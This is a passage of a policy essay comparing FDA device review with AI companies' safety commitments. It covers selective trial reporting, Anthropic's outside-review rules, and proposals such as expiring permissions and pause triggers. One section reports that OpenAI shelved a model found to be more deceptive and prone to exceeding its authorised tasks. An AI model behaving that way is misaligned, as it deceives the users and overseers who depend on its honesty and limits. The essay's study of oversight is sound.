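Device makers pay fees too, and the FDA's agreement with them sets review goals of 90 days for a 510(k) submission and 150 for a De Novo request. The agency cleared UpDoc's insulin software in 85 days and classified Caption Health's heart software in 149. Two cases are too few to show that anyone rushed, and the goals are meant to make reviews finish on time. But a researcher could repeat Carpenter's test on AI devices by checking whether those authorised just before the goal date are recalled more often than others.

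### Applicants who supply the evidence

An applicant can influence a decision without pressuring the regulator, by choosing what to study and what to report. In 2008 Turner and colleagues compared 74 antidepressant trials in the FDA's files with the versions in medical journals. The FDA considered 38 of the 74 trials (51%) positive. Journals published 51 of the trials, and 48 of those (94%) looked positive. Most of the unsuccessful trials were not published, and others were published as successes.

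The FDA was better protected than doctors from selective reporting because companies had registered their trials with it and submitted the results. AI companies have no equivalent registry. A developer can run twenty evaluations of a chatbot and report the eight that went well, and readers have no list of the other twelve.

In 2017 a Cochrane review by Lundh and colleagues found that company-sponsored studies of drugs and devices were 27% more likely than others to report favourable results on effectiveness, although they were at least as well blinded. Selective reporting is one possible reason. Another is that companies fund trials of products they already expect to work, and may drop the poor ones early. Regulators can still use company data, which is often all there is, but the finding suggests that they should ask for the complete list of studies before looking at the best one.

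Outside reviewers can also check a developer's account, provided that they don't need the developer's goodwill. Anthropic now publishes Risk Reports on the dangers of its models every three to six months. Version 3.0 of its policy requires outside review only if a report covers a model that could dramatically accelerate research and the public version omits important information. The reviewers must not have a financial interest in Anthropic. The policy's example of whom to avoid is teams whose revenue, reputation and success depend "entirely" on Anthropic and similar companies. A reviewer that earned 90% of its income from AI companies would not fit that description, but Anthropic could still reject it because the policy also requires reviewers to have reasons to be candid.

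### GPT-6.1 Astra

In September 2026 OpenAI shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, a model it had planned to release in October. Its safety chief, Saachi Jain, said the model fell short of the company's standards in alignment tests, which check whether a model behaves as its developer and users intend. The Wall Street Journal reported that the model was more deceptive and had trouble keeping to the tasks it was authorised to do. OpenAI shelved it despite having strong rivals, which suggests that competition does not always override safety concerns.

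Several things probably made the delay easier. OpenAI had a standard and a test, so the safety team could point to a failure rather than a general unease. The fault was also bad for business, because companies don't want an AI agent that deceives them or exceeds its instructions, so safety and sales staff had some reason to agree. The delay also turned out to be short, since OpenAI released a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, in November.

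A harder test would be a model that customers loved but that endangered people who never used it, and that the company could not replace for a year. Anthropic's refusal of the Pentagon's terms comes closer to that test. Anthropic gave up a valuable customer over uses that would mostly have harmed people other than the customer, though it also gained a reputation for keeping its word, which some customers and employees may value.

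### Would the proposed protections have helped?

Critics of one-sided loosening could ask for published reasons, an outside panel, permissions that expire, and specific triggers for tightening. The cases above give some idea of what each would achieve.

If OpenAI had needed to publish a reason for every change in January 2024, it would have had to mention the military ban in its announcement, and readers would not have depended on a journalist to find the deletion. But a published reason can still explain very little. Google cited global competition, which would justify dropping almost any restriction. Anthropic explained its 2026 revision much better because it admitted what had gone wrong and which danger was still hypothetical, and critics used those admissions. A useful rule would require the company to name the fact that had changed and the evidence for it. It should also require a marked-up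 copy, which Anthropic lists beside versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3 of its policy but not beside 3.0, the version that changed most. A list of changes, as Zhu proposes, would be enough for a complete rewrite.

An outside panel probably affects the conditions of a permission more than whether it is granted. When most of the FDA's skin-device panel objected, the agency went ahead but added several controls. The duty to respond matters as much as the panel. Anthropic's version 3.0 lets outside reviewers publish their disagreements but doesn't require the company to answer them. In April 2026 Anthropic gave its Long-Term Benefit Trust, a body that helps oversee the company, the power to request such reviews and approve the choice of reviewers, which makes the reviewers more independent. If Anthropic also had to reply in writing, it would have to explain why it rejected easy commitments like those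 Williams and Freund suggested.

An expiry date suits OpenAI's competitor clause particularly well. If OpenAI lowered a safeguard because of a rival's model, the change could lapse after six months unless the company showed that the rival's model was still available without comparable protection. Without that rule, OpenAI might keep the weaker safeguard long after the reason for it had gone.

Renewal dates give interested parties a time to apply pressure. The FDA's fees come up for renewal every five years, which gives industry a regular opportunity to negotiate, and the Pentagon demanded fewer restrictions when it wanted a new deployment of Claude. An expiring permission protects the public only if the restriction returns automatically when the parties don't agree on a renewal. The person who decides on the renewal should also not lose money or budget if it fails.

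Definite triggers for tightening would change Anthropic's policy most. Anthropic must delay if it has "clear evidence" of a lead or "strong evidence" about all its competitors, and it acknowledges that it will often lack the information to tell. It needs no comparable evidence to carry on. Anthropic could instead name a test result at which it would stop for 60 days and publish its findings, whatever its rivals were doing. A fixed pause would limit the commercial damage, which makes the promise more believable than an open-ended one. The FDA could similarly commit to re-examining safety data after two years for products it approves in the last weeks before a deadline.

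None of these measures removes the reason for Anthropic's retreat, which is that a company that adopts safeguards alone may lose its place to one that doesn't. Anthropic thinks the best solution is for third parties to judge the safety arguments of all leading developers. If every developer had to pass the same review, a rival's haste would no longer be a reason to lower a safeguard, although companies would have more to gain by lobbying the reviewers.

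In the Pentagon dispute, the government punished Anthropic even though the company had published its reasons and clearly stated its two limits, so companies need a different kind of protection. Whether a company can keep such a limit now depends on how the courts interpret the supply chain laws, unless Congress itself restricts autonomous weapons and mass surveillance so that "all lawful uses" no longer includes them.
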